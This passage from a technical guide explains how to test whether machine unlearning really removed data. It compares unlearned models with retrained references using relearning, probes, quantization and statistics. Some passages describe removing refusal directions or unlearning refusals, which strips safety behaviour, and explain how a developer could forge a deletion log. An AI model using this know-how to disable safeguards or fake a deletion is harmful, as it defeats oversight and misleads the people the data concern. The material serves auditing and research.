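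The form of the relearning data matters as well as its subject. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tended to take fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden cause of such recovery. In the tests for *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for cases where forgotten and retained material overlap, training on the placeholder text Lorem Ipsum marginally improved answers about forgotten subjects. The text contains no facts about those subjects, but training on it may repair some of the damage from unlearning. A tester should therefore try several kinds of data and check whether performance on unrelated questions also rises.

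### Comparing relearning curves

A relearning curve plots a model's score on the forgotten material against the amount of further training. To compare two models, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose the training data, learning rates and target score before looking at any results.
2. Train the unlearned model and the reference on the same data in the same order, with several random seeds for each.
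3. Record the scores on both forgotten and retained material after every few steps.
4. Compare the number of steps each model needs to reach the target, and count the runs that never reach it.

The result can be stated as a ratio:

speed-up = steps the reference needs ÷ steps the unlearned model needs

A speed-up of 1 means that earlier exposure to the forget set did not help the unlearned model learn faster than the reference. The speed-up is misleading if the two models start at different scores, because one needs less improvement to reach the same score. The tester can then compare gains after a fixed amount of training instead. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) does this by adding the reference's gain to the unlearned model's starting score, which gives the score to expect without any hidden memory. If the reference gains 10 points and the unlearned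 model gains 25, the unlearned model ends 15 points above the expected score, which hidden memory could explain.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested both kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The forget set was every training image of one class. They trained each model further on only five images from the forget set and counted the passes it needed to reach 90% accuracy on new images of that class.

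| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

Before this training, all four unlearned models and the references scored 0% or almost 0% on the forgotten class. SSD then recovered between 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast as the references, and POUR-D about three times as fast. Both also kept far more of their accuracy on the retained classes than the references did. The samples are small, but the ranges don't overlap. The ranges leave out the three references that never reached 90%, which makes the references look faster than they were.

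SCRUB reached the target fastest, but this is poor evidence of memory, because a model that scores 90% on one class and 0% on all the others has probably learned to give every input the same label. The references may have done this to a lesser degree, since they lost much of their accuracy on retained classes. A better target would require a minimum score on both the forgotten class and the retained classes. With a minimum of 70% on the retained classes, SSD and POUR-D would have met this target at the recorded points, but none of the references would have.

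Failure to relearn doesn't prove deletion either. Most references could relearn the class but Amnesiac could not, so by this measure Amnesiac didn't behave like a retrained model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, found a more extreme case among models that accept images. They combined many probes into a robustness score, where higher is better. Gradient ascent scored 0.881 and the reference 0.776, but for general usefulness gradient ascent scored 0.066 and the reference 0.444. They suggest that gradient ascent's robustness may partly reflect a broad inability to answer. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.759 for robustness, so the score barely separates it from the reference. This may be because models barely learn the benchmark used, MLLMU-Bench, under a standard recipe, as Khan and colleagues found.

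### A model that imitates the reference

Unlearning methods rarely match the reference's outputs closely, so it is unclear whether a closer match would also stop the knowledge from returning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a model to copy the reference directly. This isn't a practical unlearning method, because it needs the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to avoid, but it gives output matching the best possible chance of keeping the knowledge from returning.

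In their language experiment, the original was a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The reference was trained on the English alone. The researchers then trained two models, the original and one with random parameters, to reproduce the reference's predicted probabilities on both languages. The difference between each resulting copy and the reference fell almost to zero. They then trained both copies and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates.

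The copy that began as the original relearned Korean much faster than the reference, while the copy that began with random parameters relearned it at about the reference's speed. The same happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since both copies had learned to give nearly the same outputs, the first most likely relearned faster because of what it inherited in the original's parameters.

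A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers damaged an unlearned model's parameters to varying degrees by shrinking them and mixing in random noise, then trained the damaged model to recover its earlier outputs. The more they damaged the parameters, the more slowly the forgotten skill returned, and the more computation the repair took. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch, for 60% to 80% of the computation. (The advantage over other methods was less clear on WMDP, where the researchers used much less data for the repair.)

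Given these results, even a near-perfect match in outputs shows only that the unlearned model currently behaves like the reference, and the two could still diverge after an update. It is uncertain how far this applies to a request like Montenegro's, because 20 questions about one author are a tiny share of the training data, while Korean made up half of the original's. The copies' match was also an average, which could have hidden rare differences in their answers.

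### Differences inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internals can check for information that doesn't appear in its outputs. One common method is to train a small classifier to predict the forgotten answer from the model's activations. The classifier may learn the task itself rather than detect what the model retained, so the tester has to train another classifier in the same way on the reference model's activations and compare the results.

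*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) gives a simple example of a model keeping information that its output no longer reveals. The researchers used retained data to change only the last layer of a trained classifier, so every earlier layer computed exactly what it had before. In one setting, accuracy on the forgotten material still fell from 94.0% to zero, matching a retrained model, while accuracy on retained material fell by less than one point.

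For a broader comparison, Yong and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models treat the same pairs of images as similar:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per image, so XXᵀ and YYᵀ are tables of similarity between images. The angle brackets mean multiplying the tables entry by entry and summing the results, and the bars mean each table's overall size. A value of 1 means the tables are the same except for scale.

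They also measured the direction in which each model's average activations had moved from the original model's, and compared it with the direction that retraining produced. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite one.

| Model | CKA with references, forgotten class | Direction, forgotten class | Direction, retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional reference | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
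| Original | 0.580 | – | – |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 |

For images of the forgotten class, the unlearned models moved in roughly the right direction but stopped short of where retraining would have put them. For retained images, SCRUB and SSD moved partly in the opposite direction. With several methods, the remaining mismatch on the forgotten class was greatest along the direction of retraining. Yong and colleagues call this a structured difference, rather than random error.

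Yong and colleagues used ten references, which makes their finding more convincing than the earlier comparisons of activation distance, which used only one. Six of the seven unlearning methods fell outside the references' range on all six internal measures, and the seventh was inconclusive on two. An additional reference, held out as a control, showed no difference on five measures and was inconclusive on one. Yong and colleagues treat the test as one-sided, so falling inside the range doesn't show that a model has forgotten.

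The internal differences are real, but they don't measure how much a model retains. POUR-D had the highest CKA of the four methods in the table and still relearned three times as fast as the references, while Amnesiac had by far the lowest and never relearned. Like FADE, CKA can't distinguish damage from retained memory. The evidence also comes only from image classifiers made to forget a whole class.

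Other probes alter activations instead of reading them, and they need their own controls. Informal experiments from 2026 on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B began by testing whether refusals were masking retained knowledge of WMDP's biology material. The experimenter looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal, then checked on separate prompts that removing it stopped the model from refusing. Only one model passed this check. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to zero but its biology score didn't rise, so refusals probably weren't keeping the score low. The probe was inconclusive for the other five models.

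The experimenter then removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. In one model, this raised the biology score from 28% to 54%, compared with 73% for the original. Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, had no significant effect. These controls show that the choice of direction mattered, but not that the knowledge came from the forget set, because there was no retrained reference and the direction was computed partly from the original model's activations.

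### Rounding the parameters

Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values for a given scale. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0.40 and 0.45, and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.412 to 0.409. The old and new values both round to 0.40, so quantization undoes the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels kept 13% of its original knowledge of them at full precision and about 89% after quantization.

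The rounding probe largely avoids the problem of injected information because it adds no text and no training. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that it also requires no specially designed prompts. The retrained reference model is still necessary because rounding can change any model's scores. In tests of *KUDA* (2026), an unlearning method, 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the models' general usefulness but did not consistently restore forgotten knowledge.

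After 4-bit rounding, margin self-correction's score for factual recall of MUSE's forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8. It moved closer to the 33.1 that MUSE's reference model scored at full precision, but stayed below it. Without the reference, the increase would look like recovery. A proper comparison would round the reference model as well.

### Whether recovery matters in ordinary use

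The usual objection to relearning tests is that ordinary users of a company's chatbot can't change its parameters. An attacker who relearns from the forgotten text also already has that text. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, recommends relearning and quantization tests for final audits before deployment rather than for routine evaluation.

The objection is reasonable when a company keeps its model's parameters private, doesn't let anyone train the model further, and promises only that users won't see the material. Repeated sampling and added context still matter then, because any user can ask again or paste in a summary.

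Hu and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computing power can further train a model whose parameters are public, and that some companies sell further training of models they host. A developer who adapts a model to another task could bring back forgotten material by accident, as could someone who quantizes it, rounding its parameters to fit a smaller computer. The most relevant tests for these uses are quantization and training on unrelated or public data, since they resemble what people will do with the model. Relearning from the forget set is less relevant to disclosure, but it can still help to check a claim of deletion, provided the reference model gets the same training.

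## Deciding whether a remaining behaviour comes from the forgotten data

Held-out questions and probes produce a list of behaviours that the unlearned model shows and the reference lacks. Some of these come from the forget set, and others come from the unlearning method, chance, or a flaw in the reference. The tester needs the original model, several reference models, and control questions about facts that none of the models were trained on to tell these causes apart.

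### Adding the original model

The original model shows what the unlearned model could have inherited. These are the patterns that matter most:

| Original | Reference | Unlearned | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it | Lacks it | Shows it | Candidate for residual influence |
| Lacks it | Lacks it | Shows it | Side effect of unlearning |
| Shows it | Shows it | Lacks it | Over-suppression |
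| Shows it | Lacks it | Lacks it | Consistent with deletion |
| Lacks it | Shows it | Lacks it | Unlearning didn't restore something the forget set had displaced |

Suppose that, when asked what Carmen Montenegro writes, the unlearned model outputs "historical fiction" and the reference outputs "romance". If the original model also output "historical fiction", the answer may have survived unlearning. If the unlearned model instead outputs "cookbooks", and neither of the other models does, unlearning probably produced the answer. A tester who compared only the unlearned model with the reference would count both answers as possible residual influence.

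If a behaviour appears to be a side effect of unlearning, the tester should run the elicitation probes on the original model too. A model can encode a fact that it doesn't normally output, and unlearning might disturb whatever suppressed it. If the original model gives the answer after a hint, or in a few of 100 samples, the behaviour may be residual influence from the forgotten data.

Wrong answers can be as informative as right ones. If an author's year of birth is misprinted in the forget set and the unlearned model repeats the misprint, general knowledge and good guessing are both unlikely explanations.

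### Other explanations for a candidate

A candidate is only a starting point, because at least six other things can produce the same pattern.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Compute an interval that treats questions about one person as a group | The interval includes zero |
| Variation between references | Train several references with different seeds | The unlearned model scores within their expected range |
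| Mismatched recipe | Run the reference's training script on the full data | The result doesn't behave like the original model |
| Inadequate proxy | Ask the proxy about facts that only the retained data taught | The proxy doesn't know them |
| A probe that supplies the answer | Run the probe on the reference and on control questions | Scores rise there as well |
| A change in how the model guesses | Ask all three models the control questions | The unlearned model beats the reference there too |

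Treating results that share a cause as independent understates the sampling error. For BakLLaVA on MMBench, Khan and colleagues had 54 unlearned models, three for each of 18 combinations of method and learning rate. Across these models, the correlation between forget-set accuracy and distance from the reference was −0.50. The usual formula, which assumes the models are independent, would give an interval of roughly −0.68 to −0.27. The researchers instead resampled the 18 combinations as whole groups and got an interval of −0.82 to +0.07, which includes zero.

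Running more probes makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The tester can reduce this risk by naming one main probe in advance or by requiring stronger evidence from each probe.

**Variation between references.** Repeating the unlearning run doesn't measure how much retrained reference models differ from each other. The three seeds that Khan and colleagues used measure only how much unlearning varies from run to run, so they can't be used to estimate how a second reference would have behaved.

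A reference that had fewer updates or a different learning-rate schedule may be a weaker model in general. Running the reference's training script on the full data should produce a model that scores about the same as the original on both forgotten and retained questions. If it doesn't, the original and the reference differ by more than the forget set. A checkpoint saved before training on much of the retained data is usually a poor proxy for the reference. The tester should also search the retain set for the answers that the unlearned model gets right. If a retained document contains an answer, the model could have learned it there, even if the reference didn't.

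An unlearned model may answer more questions correctly than the reference without remembering the forget set, because the two models guess differently. When the reference lacks a fact, it may hedge or give an unusual answer, while the unlearned model may always give the most common answer, such as London for a birthplace. Control questions reveal this difference because neither model can know the answers. If the forget set describes invented people, the tester can base these questions on 20 extra profiles generated in the same way as the others and kept out of all training. For real material, the tester can use documents published after the training data ends, though they may differ from the forget set in subject and style.

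The control people might also just be harder or easier to guess about. Tu and colleagues' approximation for membership inference deals with the same difficulty by running the experiment twice, swapping the forget set and the untouched set in the second run, and averaging the two results. They show that if the tester instead picks two overlapping divisions of the data at random, an attack can exist that appears to succeed perfectly even against a retrained model.

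On CIFAR-10 photographs, retraining scored 0.993 out of a perfect 1 in the paper's swapped test. A model with no unlearning scored 0.587, which the paper attributes partly to the weakness of current attacks.

The swap also works for questions. It requires a second original model, trained on the control people in place of the forgotten ones, and a second unlearning run. The references can stay the same because they are trained on neither group.

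### A worked verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. The forget set describes 20 made-up people, and the tester has ten held-out questions about each, 200 in all. The original model answers 82% correctly, the unlearned model answers 24%, and five reference models trained with different seeds average 7%.

The pattern is a candidate for residual influence. The unlearned model scores 17 points above the references, and the original scores 75 points above them, so about 23% of the memorization gap remains. If all the questions were independent, the standard error of the 17-point difference would be

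√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

This gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 24 points. The calculation treats the references' answers as one set of 200, not as 1,000 separate answers, because all five references answered the same questions.

Questions about one person aren't independent, though. A model that kept a trace of someone's profile will tend to get several of that person's questions right. If the correlation between answers about the same person is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of

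1 + (questions per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

The 200 questions then give about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 5 to 29 points. It still excludes zero, but the true difference could be slight or large.

Asking more questions about the same people would help little. With 20 questions for each person, the 400 questions would provide only as much information as 83 independent ones. Spreading the 400 questions across twice as many people, with ten each, would raise that to 143.

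**How the seeds change the verdict.** The interval compares the unlearned model with the average reference, but retraining produces one model, not an average. Suppose the five references score 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%. The usual formula for the range in which a sixth should fall is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the n scores, and t is 2.78 for five of them. The range is about 2% to 12%, and a score of 24% lies well outside it.

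If the five reference models instead score 1%, 2%, 4%, 9% and 19%, the average is still 7%, but the plausible range for another retrained model runs from zero to about 29%. The unlearned model's score of 24% falls within that range, so it is no longer evidence of residual influence, even though it is higher than all five reference scores.

The formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, but these scores are lopsided, so the assumption may not hold. A tester can avoid it by ranking the models by score instead, but five references are too few. Even if the unlearned model were just another retrained model, it would have a one in six chance of ranking highest. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 references.

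**How the controls change it.** The tester also asks 200 questions about 20 people whom none of the models trained on. Here are two possible results:

| Questions | Original | References | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people | 82% | 7% | 24% |
| Controls, result A | 8% | 7% | 8% |
| Controls, result B | 8% | 7% | 21% |

In result A, the unlearned model does only 1 point better than the references on the strangers used as controls. Its lead over the references is therefore 16 points larger on the forgotten people than on the strangers, with an interval of about 2 to 30 points after allowing for the grouping by person. Since the references also score close to one another, this is reasonable evidence that the forgotten data still influences the model, though the amount is uncertain.

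In result B, the unlearned model beats the references by 17 points on the forgotten people, but it also beats them by 14 points on people it can't know anything about. The difference specific to the forgotten people is 3 points, with an interval from −13 to 19. Most of the 17-point lead therefore probably comes from a change in how the model guesses. The forget set may still have some influence, but this test hasn't detected it.

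### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety. Training on the same data in a different order produces a different model. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning method can bring models with different training histories to the same retrained target. They consider *local* methods, which calculate their updates from the forget set alone, the simplest example being gradient ascent.

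Their proof uses linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. Two models train on the same two data sets, one in the order A then B and the other in the order B then A. Each stage fits its own data while staying close to the parameters from the stage before, so the models end up slightly apart. Both then run gradient ascent on the same forget set. If Δ₀ is the difference between their parameters at the start, the difference after t steps is

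Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where I leaves the difference as it is and M depends on the step size and the forget-set inputs. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows with every step, and the rest stays the same.

Gradient ascent pushes a prediction away from the stored answer in proportion to how wrong it already is. Suppose two models have errors of 0.1 and 0.2, and each step multiplies the error by 1.5. After five steps the errors are about 0.76 and 1.52, so the gap between the models has grown from 0.1 to 0.76. Yu and colleagues prove that the gap on ordinary test inputs also grows exponentially after enough steps. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to be close to any single reference model.

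The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only after enough steps, and unrestrained gradient ascent would eventually push even a model with only one possible training history far from the reference. The theorem also assumes that both models should match the same reference. Under the stricter rule, a reference must repeat the original model's training recipe, including the order of its stages. The two models might then have different references, and the distance between the models would not by itself show that either had failed.

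Experiments by Yu and colleagues partly answer this. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. They then ran one pass of unlearning on the refusals. They acknowledge that this amounts to removing a model's safeguards, and say they chose refusals only to study the effect of training order. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after gradient ascent, so a larger number means more forgetting.

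| Position of the refusals | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot least when unlearning came straight after the stage it was meant to undo. The side effects also depended on the order. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change in mathematics accuracy after gradient ascent differed by as much as 28 points between positions. Some models that gave nearly the same predictions before unlearning diverged during it, so the starting scores don't fully explain the result.

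The other three stages always come in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would give all four versions of a model the same reference. When the versions end up far apart, at most one of them can be close to that reference. Yu and colleagues did not train it, so their results don't show which version came closest, or whether any came close.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with two differently worded compliant answers and a refusal, and varied the order of the three. They then unlearned one of the compliant answers. In four of the six orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant answers became less likely than the refusal. A method could therefore pass a test with reworded questions on one model and fail it on another trained on the same data in a different order.

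A difference from the reference may come from the order of training alone, rather than from failed deletion, if the tester mixed all the retained data into one stage or put the stages in a different order. This is a case of mismatched recipe, and training a second reference with another order shows how large the effect could be. If the tester kept the stages in their original order and left out only the forget set, both models share the rest of their history. The order may explain why the method did badly on this model, but a method that leaves an invented author's profession in the model has still failed to delete it. A change of order can easily alter a model's tone, refusals or mathematics, but it can't give the model a fact that appears only in the forget set.

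One model's failure isn't enough to show that the method fails in general. The tester would have to apply the method to original models trained in several different orders and see whether it fails on all of them. Yu and colleagues leave open how to separate the effects of training order from those of the method, and this may be impossible for a deployed model whose training order is unknown. Their theorem also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or have formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. This excludes many common methods, which add a term that trains on retained data.

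### Why the weights can't prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a tester with full access to the model can't settle the question by inspecting its weights (its parameters), because different data can lead to the same weights.

In one analogy, training is like building a castle from toy bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical bricks and the builder used only one. If the friend who lent that brick wants it back, the builder can hand over the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle alone. Nobody could tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

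Each training update averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples. Two examples that give changes of 1 and 3 have the same average as two that give 0 and 4. A developer can therefore fake a deletion by replacing each batch in the training log that contains a deleted example with a batch that doesn't, but that gives nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. The altered log describes training that never used the deleted example, but the model's weights haven't changed.

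Larger batches make forging easier. If σ² is the total variance of the update from one example, the chance that the average over b examples lies at least ε from its mean is at most

σ² ÷ (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10% for a batch of 1,000. Most batches then give almost the same update, so a suitable replacement is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew random batches that excluded the deleted example and kept the one with the closest result. With batches of 1,000, the forged update differed from the recorded one by about one millionth in parameter distance. They conclude that the only unlearning claim an auditor can check is that the developer ran a particular procedure.

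In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later disputed how practical forging is. They measured the small numerical differences that come from repeating the same training step on different hardware or software. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who recalculates the steps could detect them.

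Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that the data points able to imitate a given update within ε occupy a very small volume. Under certain conditions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 100 and r = 2, halving ε divides this upper bound on the volume by about 560 trillion. They infer that a forger would need highly unusual data points, which statistical tests could detect. This helps less against a forger who recombines ordinary training examples, as Thudi and colleagues did. In that case, the size of the error is probably the better clue.

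These replies help only an auditor who has the training log. The original argument still holds for someone who has just the final weights, because they have no steps to recalculate. The alternative is evidence that the developer carried out an unlearning procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving this cryptographically, includes defences against two known forging attacks.

Comparison with a reference remains useful despite forging. A forger picks each replacement batch to match an update that the deleted example helped produce, so the example still influences the result. Ordinary retraining picks its batches at random, so the chance that it produces a model that recites Montenegro's profile is negligible, though possible in principle. If the unlearned model recites the profile and 20 references don't, that is strong evidence of residual influence, whatever the developer's log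 contains.

### Why a match on every probe isn't proof of removal

Evidence that nothing remains of the forgotten data is much weaker. Suppose neither the unlearned model nor the reference gives a forgotten answer to any of 200 independent questions. The unlearned model could still give one on up to about 1.5% of similar questions, using the usual 95% limit of 3 ÷ 200. If it leaks on one question in 500, a test of 200 questions will miss the leak 67% of the time. The limit doesn't apply to prompts unlike any in the test, such as one with a secret trigger word.

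Even with more questions, a test can miss differences between a model and the reference. In the experiment with Korean text, a copy of the original model matched the reference's outputs almost perfectly but relearned Korean much faster than the reference did. A relearning probe would have caught that difference, but another model might pass that probe and still differ in a way that nobody has tested.

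A match also applies only to one run of the method on one forget set. Khan and colleagues describe their procedure as a technical evaluation, not a certificate of complete erasure or a test of legal compliance. They advise against presenting any combined score as proof of erasure.

### Wording the conclusion

Yoon and colleagues suggest judging an unlearning claim by its guarantee and baseline. The same rule works for writing up a test. The table assumes that the tester has already checked that the probe itself doesn't supply the answer.

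| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The original and unlearned models both exceed several matched references on forgotten facts, and the controls show no similar excess | The forget set probably still influences the model's answers to these questions. |
| The same excess, but with one reference or a proxy | The result is consistent with residual influence, but variation between references, or a gap in the proxy, could also explain it. |
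| Correct answers from the unlearned model, with no reference | The model can still produce this information. Whether it comes from the forget set is unknown. |
| An interval too wide to show either a difference or a match | The test was inconclusive. |
| An interval wholly within a margin set in advance | On these probes, the model matched retraining to within the stated margin. |
| The original and reference show a behaviour that the unlearned model lacks | The method blocked or damaged something that the retained data support. |
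| Only the unlearned model shows a behaviour | Unlearning appears to have introduced this behaviour. |
| An audited log of retraining without the forget set | The developer retrained without these examples, as far as the audit could establish. |

None of the behavioural results permits "the data have been deleted" or "the model has no memory of this person".

A tester who knows how a method works can also name the mechanism in the write-up. Yoon and colleagues distinguish between lowering the probability of an answer, scrambling the model's internal response to a subject, replacing one answer with another, training the model to refuse, and filtering inputs or outputs. A developer who has added a filter can truthfully say that the product no longer discloses a person's address, but would need a comparison with a retrained model to say that the model has unlearned it.

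In the invented example, if the reference models' scores are close together and the control gives result A, a defensible statement would be, "The unlearned model correctly answered 24% of 200 held-out questions about the forgotten people, while five retrained models averaged 7%. The 17-point difference (95% interval 5 to 29, allowing for ten questions per person) did not appear on questions about people outside the training data. The forget set probably still influences the model's answers about the forgotten people."
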